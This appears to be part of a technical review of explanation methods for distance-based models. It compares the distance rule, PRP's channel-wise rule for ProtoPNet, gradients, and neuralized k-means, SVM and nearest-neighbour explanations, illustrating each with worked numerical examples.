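When relevance is based on distances, something missing from the input can receive it. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class model on neutral online comments, representing each comment by the words it contained, and then explained its scores for personal attacks. In a comment that began with an ironic "Fantastic!", that word received the most relevance because it is rare in neutral comments. Common words such as "the", "to" and "and" also received relevance because the comment did not contain them. Similarly, the third channel in the example has a value of 0.5 in the prototype and only 0.2 in the patch, so 90% of the distance comes from a feature that the patch partly lacks. A list of missing words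 is easy to read, but a missing visual feature has no obvious pixels to highlight.

### Why outliers and inliers need different explanations

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that explaining why an input is unusual is a different problem from explaining why it is normal. An image counts as an aeroplane if it matches any stored aeroplane, which calls for a maximum over similarities. It counts as an outlier only if it matches none of them, which calls for a minimum over distances. Detecting outliers with a maximum over similarities would require a template for every possible image without an aeroplane, and there are astronomically many such images.

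The two scores also differ far from the data. A measure of outlierness grows without limit as the input moves away from the data, whereas a measure of normality, or inlierness, has an upper limit and falls to zero.

ProtoPNet's similarity meets the definition of inlierness, since it cannot exceed 9.21 and approaches zero at large distances. It is even a simple function of the t-Student kernel. Rearranging the formula gives

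similarity = log(1 + (1 − ε) / (d² + ε))

and the fraction is the kernel 1/(a + d²) with a = ε, times a constant close to 1. ProtoPNet then takes a maximum over positions, the structure that Kauffmann and colleagues recommend for inliers.

For inliers, the method stops propagation at the support vectors, so the input variables receive no relevance. Each support vector receives relevance equal to its own weighted similarity. The case of a single support vector and an input identical to it motivates this choice. The support vector clearly explains the high score, but the kernel depends only on distance, so the score falls equally fast in every direction and nothing in the function distinguishes one input variable from another.

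For outliers, they make the opposite choice. Two support vectors look almost the same from far away, so identifying the nearest one gives little information. The useful information is how far and in which direction the input lies from the data, and the input variables describe that direction.

If this argument were applied to ProtoPNet, one could report that "this patch matched the woodpecker's head with a score of 6.5" but could not divide the 6.5 among channels. The argument holds strictly only at a perfect match. Elsewhere the function has a preferred direction, but it lies along the remaining difference between patch and prototype, so it describes what is wrong with the match. A user who wants a pixel map of the match still has to assign some relevance to the channels, because relevance can only reach the backbone through them.

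In one of several tests of their rule for outliers, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a model on images with a handwritten digit of one class in the left panel and a blank right panel. When they replaced the blank panel with a digit from another class, the relevance correctly moved to the right. When they also replaced the left digit with one from another class, both panels received relevance. A comparison model, which divided each squared difference by that pixel's variance in the training data, gave little relevance to the left panel. This is expected from its formula, because pixels in the blank panel hardly varied during training, so any change there counted heavily.

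In another test, they divided CIFAR-10 photographs into patches of 7 × 7 pixels and trained a model on 30,000 of them. They then removed one input variable at a time from the comparison with all support vectors, which sets its differences to zero, and measured how fast the outlier score fell. An ordinary deletion test does not work for outlier scores because deleting a pixel can make an image more unusual. The score fell faster when the distance rule set the order of removal than when the order came from squared gradients, the squared difference to the nearest support vector, an edge detector or random choice.

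This test strongly favours squared differences. With a single support vector, removing variable i lowers the squared distance by exactly (x_i − u_i)², so ordering the variables by squared difference must be optimal. With many support vectors, this order is not guaranteed to be the best, because each vector has its own differences, and the test then mainly measures how well a rule combines them. The test provides no evidence about similarity scores, for which the highest-ranked channel would be the one whose removal raises the score most.

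### The distance rule in image anomaly detection

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* extends the rule to three kinds of detector by writing each as a sequence of features, distances and pooling. A kernel density estimator compares an image with all its training images. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs an image, then measures the distance between the original and the reconstruction. A deep one-class model measures how far a feature vector is from a fixed centre.

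Its derivation for the distance layer uses a Taylor expansion around the template μ, the point with which the model compares the input. The squared distance and its first derivatives are zero there, so a first-order expansion gives every variable zero relevance. The second-order terms are the squared differences, which add up to the full squared distance without cross terms. This gives the same rule as before, c(a_i − μ_i)², where a_i is the input to the distance layer and c is the relevance per unit of squared distance.

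The paper compares the resulting maps with known defects in two image collections, MNIST-C (altered handwritten digits) and MVTec (products and surfaces). It defines a Clever Hans score as detection accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, minus the cosine similarity between the map and the true defect. A high score means a model detects anomalies well but its map matches the true defect poorly.

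For MVTec's images of wood, the kernel density estimator had a detection accuracy of 94.7% and a Clever Hans score of 62.6, which leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.32. In one example, the defects were small holes, but most of the relevance went to the grain of the wood. For toothbrushes, the deep model had a detection accuracy of 96.4% and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, which leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.20.

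The paper attributes the kernel density estimator's failure to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where the distances from an image to all the training images become nearly equal. The outlier score then approximates the squared distance to the average training image. This distance is a sum over all pixels, so many small differences can outweigh a few large ones. If 10,000 pixels of harmless grain each differ from the average by 0.1, they contribute 100 to the squared distance. A hole of 100 pixels in the same image that each differ by 0.8 contributes only 64. The distance rule would correctly assign 61% of the relevance to the grain, which supplied 61% of the squared distance.

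The Clever Hans score depends on the maps being faithful, since a poor propagation rule would lower the cosine similarity just as a poor detector would. This is a minor problem for the kernel density estimator, whose distance is between pixels and divides exactly, but a larger one for the deep model, whose relevance must pass through many layers.

For those layers, the paper requires the centre to be at the origin. Each feature's relevance is then proportional to its squared activation, so an inactive feature receives none, as the ordinary LRP rules for the layers below require. ProtoPNet's prototypes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in each channel. If a channel is 0.5 in the prototype and almost 0 in the patch, it contributes about 0.25 to the squared distance even though it is barely active. The derivation does not cover this case, so it does not justify continuing the distance rule into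 ProtoPNet's backbone.

### How PRP divides a similarity score

Gautam and colleagues start from the similarity score and give more relevance to channels that match more closely. For each channel c at the winning position, PRP takes the squared difference d_c = (z_c − p_c)² and computes what they call a channel-wise similarity:

γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε)

The channel then receives

R_c = γ_c / (Σ_k γ_k + ε) · R

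where R is the relevance at the position. The extra ε in the denominator has almost no effect, so the channels together receive practically the whole score.

In the example, the three values of γ are 99, 10,000 and 11. PRP therefore divides the score of 2.40 into about 0.023, 2.371 and 0.003.

| Channel | Prototype | Patch | Squared difference | Share under the distance rule | Share under PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
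| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.1% |

The distance rule identifies the channels that keep the patch away from the prototype, while PRP identifies the channels where the two agree most closely. Both are sensible ways to compare the same pair of vectors, but a map based on one would mislead a reader who expected the other.

Neither rule measures how much the score depends on each channel. One way to measure it is to replace the patch's value in a single channel with a neutral value, such as 0.5, and recompute the similarity. Replacing the first channel lowers the score from 2.40 to 1.61, and replacing the second lowers it to 1.58. The two matches therefore contribute almost equally to the score (0.79 and 0.82), although PRP gives the second channel about 100 times as much relevance as the first. Replacing the third channel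 raises the score to 4.61, because 0.5 is exactly the prototype's value in that channel. These results depend on the choice of neutral value, as DeepLIFT's contributions depend on its reference input, but no reasonable choice would produce a ratio of 100 in this example.

PRP's shares exaggerate because the quantities it normalises are not parts of the similarity. The three values of γ add up to about 10,110, which does not appear in ProtoPNet's forward computation. Dividing by this sum guarantees only that relevance is conserved.

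The same fractions arise in the one-class models, but from a different computation. With a t-Student kernel, Kauffmann and colleagues define the outlier score as the harmonic mean of the adjusted distances h_j, and their Taylor expansion gives each support vector a share of (1/h_j) / Σ_i (1/h_i). Substituting d_c + ε for h_j gives PRP's shares, apart from the tiny ε in the denominator. The harmonic mean acts as a soft minimum, which is small when any input is small. This suits support vectors because an input close to any one of them is normal. PRP's rule would follow from a Taylor expansion if ProtoPNet counted a patch as a match whenever any one channel matched, but ProtoPNet adds the squared differences, so a high score requires all the channels to match.

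An exact account of the score is possible if the shares may be negative. Integrated gradients, applied to the similarity along the line from the prototype to the patch, explains the drop from the maximum of 9.21 to 2.40. Because the similarity depends only on the distance, this drop of 6.81 divides in the same proportions as the distance:

2.40 ≈ 9.21 − 0.68 − 0 − 6.13

The distance rule thus explains the score's drop from its starting value of 9.21. That starting value is not divided among channels, because of the same symmetry that led Kauffmann and colleagues to stop at the support vectors.

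### Perfect matches and inactive channels

The most important extreme case for PRP's rule is the perfect match between a prototype and the photograph that projection copied it from. Every d_c is then zero and every γ_c is 10,000, so the rule divides the score equally among the channels. With the 128 channels that Gautam and colleagues use, each receives 0.78% of the score, or 0.072 out of 9.21.

The channels receive equal shares whatever the prototype contains. A channel with a value of 0.95 receives the same relevance as one with a value of 0.02, and a prototype of a beak has the same shares as a prototype of a wing. This may be the best division available, since no other respects the symmetry of the function at that point. However, the channel step then adds no information to the prototype's own picture.

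One of Gautam and colleagues' maps is of this kind. It is for the watermarked horse photograph that supplied the prototype, and it marks the watermark's text. If the prototype still equals its source patch, all the channels entered the backbone with equal relevance, so the detail in the map must come from the rules for the backbone. The map then shows which pixels produced the patch as a whole.

Inactive channels are a problem for imperfect matches because a channel near zero in both vectors has a tiny squared difference and therefore a large γ. If the second channel of the example were 0 instead of 0.1 in both vectors, its share would still be 98.9%, even though the feature would be absent from both the prototype and the patch.

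A more realistic case has 128 channels. Suppose 100 are almost inactive in both vectors and each differ by 0.001, while the other 28 are active and each differ by 0.05. The squared distance is 0.07 and the similarity is about 2.7, a moderately good match. PRP gives the 100 inactive channels 98.9% of the relevance and the 28 active channels 1.1%. The distance rule instead gives the active channels 99.9%.

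A feature missing from both the patch and the prototype can be evidence that they match. The lack of a white wing bar may distinguish one bird species from another, and ProtoPNet's distance does count agreement on an inactive channel. But some channels are probably inactive in most patches of most images. Such a channel would receive a large share of the similarity score for many prototypes without helping to tell them apart. How often this happens depends on how sparse the latent patches are, which could be measured on a small sample of patches from a trained network.

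The size of ε determines how strict PRP is about what counts as agreement. A channel that differs by √ε, here 0.01, has half the γ of an exact match, and one that differs by 0.1 has about a hundredth of it. Gautam and colleagues describe ε as a small constant for numerical stability, but it has a large effect on the shares:

| ε | Similarity | PRP shares of the three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 31%, 63%, 6% |
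| 0.0001 | 2.40 | 1.0%, 98.9%, 0.1% |
| 0.000001 | 2.40 | 0.01%, 99.99%, 0.001% |

The similarity barely changes over this range, while the first channel's share falls from almost a third to a hundredth of a percent. Using a larger ε only in the channel rule would give more moderate shares and make the rule less sensitive to small changes in a close match, without altering the network. With ε = 0.0001, moving the patch's second channel from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces that channel's share from 98.9% to 47%, although the similarity falls only from 2.40 to 2.31.

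Both rules also depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the latent space leaves every distance and similarity unchanged, but it could turn the differences of 0.1, 0 and 0.3 into 0.316, 0 and 0. The one-class models avoid this problem when their inputs are pixels or words, which are meaningful in themselves. A backbone's channel may not correspond to anything a person could name, and dividing the score among channels is then only an intermediate step toward dividing it among pixels.

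### The gradient of the similarity

Gradient maps avoid the need for a special rule by computing how the similarity responds to small changes. The gradient follows from the chain rule. The similarity is log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε), so its slope with respect to the squared distance is

1/(d² + 1) − 1/(d² + ε) = −(1 − ε) / [(d² + 1)(d² + ε)]

The squared distance has a slope of 2(z_c − p_c) with respect to channel c. Multiplying the two gives

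∂similarity/∂z_c = −2(1 − ε)(z_c − p_c) / [(d² + 1)(d² + ε)]

At a perfect match, z_c − p_c is zero in every channel, so the whole gradient is zero. This is what one would expect at a maximum, where no small change can improve the score. The length of the gradient is

2(1 − ε)d / [(d² + 1)(d² + ε)]

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives 3d⁴ + (1 + ε)d² = ε. For small ε, the first term is negligible, so the gradient's magnitude is largest at a distance of about √ε.

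| Distance d | Similarity | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 9.20 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.52 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 19.6 |
| 0.316 | 2.40 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

A match at a distance of 0.001 and one at 0.1 have gradients of almost the same length, although the first score is twice the second. The strength of a gradient map therefore doesn't reliably show how strong a match is. The woodpecker's head and wing have scores of 6.499 and 4.392, and their gradients have lengths of about 50 and 18. Both matches are at distances beyond the one where gradient length peaks, so the better match still has the longer gradient.

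The effect is more serious on the prototype's own picture, which the user needs in order to understand the prototype. Each pixel's gradient is the gradient at the latent patch passed back through the backbone, so if the patch's gradient is zero, every pixel's gradient is zero too and the map is blank. Rounding errors may leave tiny values, but software that rescales each map to its own maximum would turn them into a visible, meaningless pattern.

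SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image, and the noise moves the patch away from its exact match with the prototype. But the gradient has opposite signs on opposite sides of the prototype, so if the backbone were linear around the image, symmetric noise would produce gradients that cancel on average. Any map that remains must come from the backbone's curvature, changes in the winning position or the limited number of noisy copies. Averaging squared gradients avoids the cancellation but loses the signs.

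When the patch and prototype differ, the gradient points along the difference between them. In the example, its values are 1.8, 0 and 5.4, with zero for the channel that matches perfectly. Squaring these values gives shares of 10%, 0% and 90%, the same as the distance rule. Like that rule, a gradient map emphasises the channels where the match could improve. Multiplying each gradient value by the patch's activation instead gives 1.45, 0 and 1.09. The first channel then exceeds the third because it is more active, and the total of 2.54 no longer equals the score.

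Kauffmann and colleagues make a related criticism of squared gradients in outlier detection. The gradient of an unsquared distance has the same length however far away the input is, so it does not show how unusual the input is. They conclude that squared gradients explain how a function varies, while an attribution should explain its value.

The two formulas given for ProtoTree's similarity have very different gradients near a match. The gradient of exp(−d) has length exp(−d), which approaches 1 near a match, but it is undefined at the match itself, where the function has a sharp peak. The gradient of exp(−d²) has length 2d·exp(−d²), which is greatest at a distance of about 0.71 and falls to zero at a match.

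The difference between a rule and its gradient can also affect software. *prp.py* is a script from the code for ProtoVAE, a later prototype model by the PRP paper's first author. ProtoVAE compares a single feature vector for the whole image with each prototype. The script computes 1/(d_c + ε) for every channel and calls PyTorch's backward function on the result. It does not divide by the sum over channels or multiply by a similarity score, so the total relevance no longer equals that score.

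The backward call appears to have a larger effect. The script replaces the backbone's layers with versions that follow LRP rules, but it computes the squared difference and its reciprocal with ordinary PyTorch operations, which the backward function differentiates. The backbone would then receive

−2(z_c − p_c) / (d_c + ε)²

instead of 1/(d_c + ε). With the vectors p and z and ε = 0.0001, this gives about 1,961, 0 and 74, or shares of 96%, 0% and 4%. The second channel, which receives almost everything under the published rule, now receives nothing. The sign also depends on whether the patch's value is above or below the prototype's, and at a perfect match every channel receives zero.

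Gautam and colleagues released separate code for ProtoPNet, so the script is not evidence that their published maps have this fault. Anyone who adapts the script can check for the fault by running it on an input whose feature vector equals the prototype. For that input, the published rule gives every channel the same positive relevance, while differentiating the reciprocal gives a blank map.

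## Explaining why one prototype is nearer than another

The distance rule and PRP's rule each explain a patch's match to a single prototype. A user may instead want to know why the patch matched one woodpecker-head prototype better than another. A contrastive explanation shows why by dividing the difference between the two distances among the channels.

The running example keeps the prototype p and the patch z, and adds a rival prototype q:

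p = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5)

q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.5)

z = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2)

The squared distance from z is 0.10 to p and 0.58 to q, so p is nearer by 0.48. The first channel contributes 0.49 − 0.01 = 0.48 to this difference. The second contributes nothing because all three vectors have the same value there. The third contributes 0.09 − 0.09 = 0 because the patch differs from both prototypes by the same amount.

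The whole difference therefore comes from the first channel. The distance rule assigned this channel only 10% of the distance to p, and PRP assigned it only 1% of the similarity.

### The linear form of the difference

Let μ_c be the nearer centre and μ_k its rival. Expanding the two squared distances from an input x gives

‖x − μ_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μ_k·x + ‖μ_k‖²

‖x − μ_c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μ_c·x + ‖μ_c‖²

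Subtracting the second line from the first removes ‖x‖², the only term that is quadratic in the input. The remainder is a weighted sum with a bias:

h_k = w·x + b, with w = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

For p and q, w is (1.6, 0, 0) and b is 0.27 − 1.07 = −0.80. With x = z, the sum is 1.28 − 0.80 = 0.48, as before.

LRP's rules for weighted sums can answer the contrastive question, without the special rules that a single distance needs. However, the basic rule gives the first channel 1.28 and assigns −0.80 to the bias, so the channels together receive more than the difference they are supposed to explain.

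Kauffmann and colleagues used this rule in the 2019 version of their clustering paper. In a revision from December 2021, Kauffmann and colleagues instead measured each input from the midpoint m = (μ_c + μ_k)/2:

R_i = w_i (x_i − m_i)

The midpoint is equally far from both centres, so h_k is zero there, and the shares add up to h_k exactly. They are also the Shapley values of h_k with the midpoint as the reference input. Multiplying out the formula gives

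R_i = (x_i − μ_ik)² − (x_i − μ_ic)²

which is the distance rule applied to the rival minus the distance rule applied to the nearer centre.

The choice of reference can change the sign of a channel's share. If the rival is r = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), the patch is nearer to p than to r by 0.40, entirely because its third channel, at 0.2, is closer to p's 0.5 than to r's 0.9. That channel has a weight of −0.8. The basic rule gives it a share of 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 and assigns the remaining 0.56 to the bias, so the only channel that favours p appears to count against p. The midpoint rule gives the channel a share of (0.2 − 0.7) × (−0.8) = 0.40.

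### Clustering models as neural networks

The k-means algorithm divides data into clusters and assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre. Kauffmann and colleagues neuralize a finished k-means model by giving every rival of cluster c a linear neuron h_k, then taking the minimum:

f_c = min over k ≠ c of h_k

This output is positive exactly when the model assigns x to cluster c, and the conversion needs no retraining. The first layer here is linear, whereas the one-class networks described earlier computed distances in their first layer. Each neuron in the linear layer therefore has a fixed direction in input space that separates one centre from another.

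Both versions use the soft rule to pass relevance back through the minimum, with shares proportional to exp(−β h_k). The 2019 version also uses a soft minimum in the forward pass, which makes f_c the logarithm of the odds that x belongs to cluster c. The 2021 version uses a hard minimum in the forward pass and softens only the backward pass. It sets β to 1 divided by the average of f_c over the data.

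With q and r as rivals of p, their neurons have values of 0.48 and 0.40, so f_c is 0.40. If 0.40 is also the average of f_c over the data, β is 2.5, and the rule sends 45% of the relevance to q's neuron and 55% to r's. The first channel then receives 0.18 and the third 0.22. Winner-take-all would give the third channel the full 0.40, and the map would omit the feature that rules out q.

Kernel k-means handles clusters with more complicated shapes. In the version that Kauffmann and colleagues neuralize, several support vectors represent each cluster, and the distance to a cluster is a soft minimum of the squared distances to its support vectors. The network has a linear neuron for every pair of vectors u_i from cluster c and u_j from a rival cluster:

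h_ij = 2(u_i − u_j)·x + ‖u_j‖² − ‖u_i‖²

The network then takes a soft maximum over i, because a point has to be near only one member of its own cluster. Next, it takes a soft minimum over j, because the point has to be farther from every member of the rival cluster. The last layer takes the minimum over the rival clusters.

This order of pooling, with the maximum over x's own cluster taken before the minimum over the rival cluster, reproduces the comparison between clusters. Suppose x has squared distances of 0.10 and 0.30 to its own cluster's vectors, and 0.58 and 0.50 to a rival's. With hard pooling, the rival cluster is farther by 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The differences are 0.48 and 0.28 for the rival vector at 0.58, and 0.40 and 0.20 for the one at 0.50. The maxima are 0.48 and 0.40, and the smaller one equals the difference between the clusters.

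Kauffmann and colleagues show that the network makes the same cluster assignments as ordinary kernel k-means, which compares distances to centres in the kernel's feature space, when the clusters are about equally spread out. Otherwise, the assignments can differ. The number of neurons grows with the square of the number of support vectors, so they recommend keeping about ten support vectors per cluster, which gives about 100 neurons for each rival cluster.

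Deep k-means measures distances between feature vectors from a neural network. The linear layer and the minimum follow that network, and standard LRP rules carry the relevance back through it to the input. Some deep clustering models turn distances into cluster probabilities with the t-Student kernel, and Kauffmann and colleagues found no equivalent network for them. This matters for ProtoPNet because its similarity is a function of the same kernel.

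### Tests of the cluster explanations

In the 2019 version, Kauffmann and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fixed the clusters in advance, one for each digit. Their standard k-means model stored the average image of each class and classified 63% of the digits correctly. A kernel model with ten support vectors per class and a deep model with three layers both classified more than 90% correctly.

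For an image of a "3", the maps mark two blank areas at the left edge of the digit, where ink would turn the "3" into an "8". The network also lets us follow the relevance through each rival's neuron separately. For a "0", the relevance that passes through the neuron for "1" forms a vertical bar.

To compare explanation methods, they found a root point for each image, the nearest image at which the evidence for the original image's cluster falls to zero. They then replaced the original image's pixels with those of the root point, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the evidence fell. They ranked the pixels of all test images together, so a good method also had to assign more relevance to images with stronger evidence.

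They built four baselines that do not use the neural network structure:

- the squared gradient of the cluster evidence
- the gradient multiplied by the input
- the squared difference between the image and its root point, scaled to add up to the evidence
- integrated gradients along the line from the root point to the image

The neuralized method did better than the squared gradient and gradient times input, but worse than the two baselines that use the root point. Kauffmann and colleagues caution that these two baselines had an advantage, because the test replaced pixels with values from the same root point. The two baselines are also much slower, since each image requires a search for its root point.

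The advantage is easy to see with only two clusters, because the evidence is then linear. Replacing pixel i lowers the evidence by exactly w_i times the difference between the image and the root point at that pixel. Integrated gradients assigns the pixel the same amount, so no other ranking can make the evidence fall faster. The squared-difference baseline gives identical shares. With ten clusters the evidence is only piecewise linear, but both baselines still describe the change that the test makes. The result is therefore good evidence against the gradient methods that need little compute, but weak evidence on whether the root-point methods explain a cluster better.

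The main text of the 2021 revision replaces the MNIST test with a broader one. Kauffmann and colleagues start from an empty data point and add features in order of relevance. They fill in the missing features with plausible values from a density model, or with zeros when the features are network activations. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how early the original cluster assignment returns. With network activations, integrated gradients again shares the test's reference point of zero, but it still scored below the neuralized method on all six deep models.

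The neuralized method scored highest in 14 of 16 combinations of data and model. One exception was a set of sales data, where it scored 87.21 and a ranking by squared feature values scored 87.28. The other was a deep model with 1,000 clusters, where it scored 23.40, barely above a random ranking (22.98) and well below the squared-feature ranking (32.45). Favoring positive contributions more strongly in the convolutional layers made it the best method for that model too.

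One of the baselines also isolates the effect of soft pooling. It uses the squared differences from the formula above but only for the nearest rival, which makes it the midpoint rule with winner-take-all. On five datasets with standard k-means, the soft rule scored a modest 1.65 to 3.99 points higher. The two methods are identical when there are only two clusters.

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, applied the method to stock prices. They described each trading day from 1992 to 2012 by the 45 correlations between ten industrial sectors, grouped the days into eight clusters, and computed the relevance of every correlation. A simpler model that used only the eight most relevant correlations reproduced 90% of the cluster assignments.

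Wand and colleagues note that a relevant correlation has to distinguish one cluster from the others, but need not be unusually strong or weak. The same would hold for prototypes. If two woodpecker prototypes both contain a red crown, a contrastive map gives the crown little or no relevance, even if it is the main reason that the patch resembles either of them. The map therefore cannot replace an explanation of why the patch matches a prototype.

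### Support vector machines and nearest neighbours

*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends neuralization from clusters to classifiers that compare an input with labelled training examples.

A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel computes

f(x) = Σ_i α_i exp(−γ‖x − u_i‖²) − Σ_j α_j exp(−γ‖x − u_j‖²) + θ

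The first sum runs over support vectors of the positive class and the second over those of the negative class. The α values are weights, γ sets how fast the kernel falls with distance, and θ is a bias. The sign of f determines the class.

The gradient of f is often a poor guide to that decision. Suppose p is the only positive support vector and q the only negative one, each with weight 1, with no bias and γ = 10. At z, the gradient is about (0.78, 0, 2.19). It points mostly along the third channel, where p and q are identical, because f has a peak near p and the patch differs most from p in that channel.

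Bley and colleagues replace f with a three-layer network:

1. Each pair of opposite-class support vectors has a linear neuron z_ij = (x − m_ij)·w_ij + b_ij, where m_ij is their midpoint, w_ij = 2(u_i − u_j) and b_ij = (1/γ) log(α_i/α_j).
2. A smooth maximum pools these neurons over the positive support vectors i.
3. A smooth minimum pools the results over the negative support vectors j.

If θ is zero, the output is

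g(x) = (1/γ) log(positive sum / negative sum)

Otherwise, θ is added to the sum for the class it favours. The logarithm of the ratio is positive when the positive sum is larger, so g and f always give the same class. In the example, g(z) is 0.48 and its gradient is (1.6, 0, 0), which is nonzero only in the channel that separates p from q.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k training examples closest to the input. With k = 5, the positive class wins if its third-nearest example is closer than the third-nearest example of the negative class. In general, the decision depends on the neighbour with rank (k + 1)/2 in each class. The equivalent network uses the same linear neurons without the b_ij term, and its pooling layers select values by rank.

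Two new parameters control how relevance passes back through these networks. For nearest neighbours, κ sets how many ranks on either side of the deciding one receive equal shares of relevance. Bley and colleagues recommend κ = (k − 1)/2, which includes the k nearest examples of each class. For support vector machines, the soft rule with β = γ determines how relevance is shared.

The parameter η places the reference point for the linear layer somewhere between the origin and the midpoint:

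R = Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j (x − η m_ij) ⊙ w_ij

Here p_i and p_j are the pooling shares, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. Setting η to 1 gives the midpoint rule, while η = 0 gives the gradient of g times the input. For the single pair p and q, η = 1 assigns 0.48 to the first channel and η = 0 assigns 1.28. Setting η to 0.8 assigns 0.64, which is more than the output of 0.48, so changing η can break conservation. Based on experiments on 130 artificial datasets, Bley and colleagues use 0.8 for nearest neighbours and a value that rises with γ for support vector machines.

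The double sum looks expensive, but it separates into one sum over each class. At η = 1 it becomes

R = Σ_j p_j (x − u_j)² − Σ_i p_i (x − u_i)²

with the squares taken channel by channel. With 1,000 support vectors in each class, the computation involves 2,000 terms instead of a million pairs. The case η = 0 separates in the same way, and any other η is a weighted average of the two. The whole explanation costs about as much as evaluating the original classifier twice.

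Bley and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets by replacing features in order of relevance with values from a density model. They recorded +1 while the predicted class stayed the same and −1 once it had changed, then averaged over the curve. Scores range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. The baselines included occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing features in random orders. Some results were:

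| Dataset | Support vector machine: LRP | Best baseline | Nearest neighbours: LRP | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 0.040 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.718 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.354 | 0.494 | 0.189 | 0.850 |
| Wine Quality | 0.277 | 0.326 | 0.393 | 0.426 |
| Catalyst | −0.116 | −0.186 | 0.369 | 0.487 |
| Car Evaluation | 0.058 | 0.023 | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| Rice | 0.696 | 0.647 | 0.683 | 0.661 |

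For support vector machines, LRP had the best score on six of the eleven datasets and the second-best on two. For nearest neighbours, it was best on nine. Gradient methods cannot explain a nearest-neighbour vote, which changes only in jumps, so LRP was compared only with occlusion and SHAP in that case.

The largest gains came on the two medical image collections, BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, which have 784 features each. The comparison also disadvantages SHAP most on these collections, because Bley and colleagues used only ten random removal orders for it. More orders would probably improve its scores but require more computation. The evidence that LRP is better on a small computing budget is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better in general.

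Bley and colleagues measured the effect of each step of their method in an ablation on the support vector machines. They applied gradient times input first to the original function f and then to the neuralized function g, and finally switched to their own propagation rules. Rewriting the function improved the scores on every dataset, and the new rules improved them further. On BreastMNIST, the two steps together reduced the score from 0.222 to 0.040. The gains were largest for models with a high γ, whose functions have sharp peaks around the training examples. ProtoPNet's similarity function has the same kind of peak around each prototype.

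### From cluster centres to part prototypes

Neither Kauffmann and colleagues nor Bley and colleagues apply these methods to ProtoPNet or another network with part prototypes. The closest experiment is in the clustering paper, where Kauffmann and colleagues analyzed VGG-16. They took the feature vectors at all positions of one image, scaled them to unit length, sorted them into eight clusters with k-means, and traced the evidence for each cluster back to the pixels. In a painting of dogs playing poker, clusters from the last convolutional block corresponded to a lamp, a picture on the wall and the dogs.

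These feature vectors are latent patches. The cluster centres resemble prototypes, but they came from the image under study and had no class labels. The procedure also added up relevance from many positions, whereas ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype.

Kauffmann and colleagues also compared such maps with hand-drawn object outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The maps matched the outlines better than those of the competing methods did, except at the last block, where a version of NetDissect did better. ProtoPNet places its prototype layer after that block. However, a map that matches an outline is not necessarily faithful, because a network may recognise an object from a small part of it.

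The linear form is exact for a classifier that represents each image by one vector and chooses the class of the nearest prototype. A class may have several prototypes, since the layers for kernel k-means can handle them with hard pooling instead of soft pooling.

For such a classifier, a contrastive explanation also works at a perfect match, where z equals p. The difference in squared distance is then 0.64, and the midpoint rule assigns all of it to the first channel, whereas neither the earlier rules nor the gradient distinguishes the channels. A contrastive map of a prototype's own source image could therefore show how the prototype differs from a chosen rival. The map also gives almost no relevance to channels that are inactive in both prototypes, although these channels can dominate PRP's shares.

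In ProtoPNet, the comparison is no longer linear because the similarity includes a logarithm. At the patch z, the similarities to p and q are 2.397 and 1.002, so p leads by 1.395. Raising the patch's third channel from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the lead to 3.49, even though the difference in squared distance stays at 0.48 because p and q have the same value in that channel. The third channel therefore affects how far p is ahead, although the midpoint rule gives it no relevance.

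Integrated gradients can divide the actual lead in similarity among the channels. Both similarities are equal at the midpoint between p and q, so the path can start there and end at z. The three channels then receive about 2.15, 0 and −0.76. The negative share arises because the similarity function is steeper near a match, so a mismatch that both prototypes share lowers p's similarity more than q's. The linear form still correctly identifies the prototype nearer to the patch, because the logarithmic similarity preserves the order of the distances, but it does not explain the size of the lead that reaches the classifier.

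Max pooling creates a further problem because the prototypes may have their best matches at different positions. Suppose another patch in the image is y = (0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Its squared distance to q is 0.04, which raises q's similarity score to 3.26. This is higher than p's score for the whole image, although p is still nearer at z. The difference between the prototypes' minimum squared distances is ‖y − q‖² − ‖z − p‖², where the terms ‖y‖² and ‖z‖² do not cancel, so the comparison no longer reduces to a single linear neuron that could be explained.

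ProtoPNet's class scores also depend on more than two prototypes. A support vector machine adds up kernel values first, so Bley and colleagues can take one logarithm of each class's total. ProtoPNet takes a logarithm for each prototype and then computes a weighted sum of the results. No single nearest competing prototype decides the class, so the user has to choose which prototypes to compare.

An exact contrastive map is still possible if the user fixes the position that max pooling selected for p and asks only why that patch is nearer to p than to q. The midpoint rule then divides the difference in squared distance without approximation. The caption would need to name q and state that the comparison concerns only this patch, since q's score may come from elsewhere in the image.

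## Dot-product and cosine similarity

Many later prototype networks compare patches with prototypes by a dot product or a cosine instead of a distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) lists TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and HyperPG among those that use cosine similarity. It also credits the ProtoPNeXt project with showing that this change is the main reason for the accuracy of the best recent models. ProtoPFormer uses a vision transformer but still relies on Euclidean distance, so the backbone does not determine the choice of measure.

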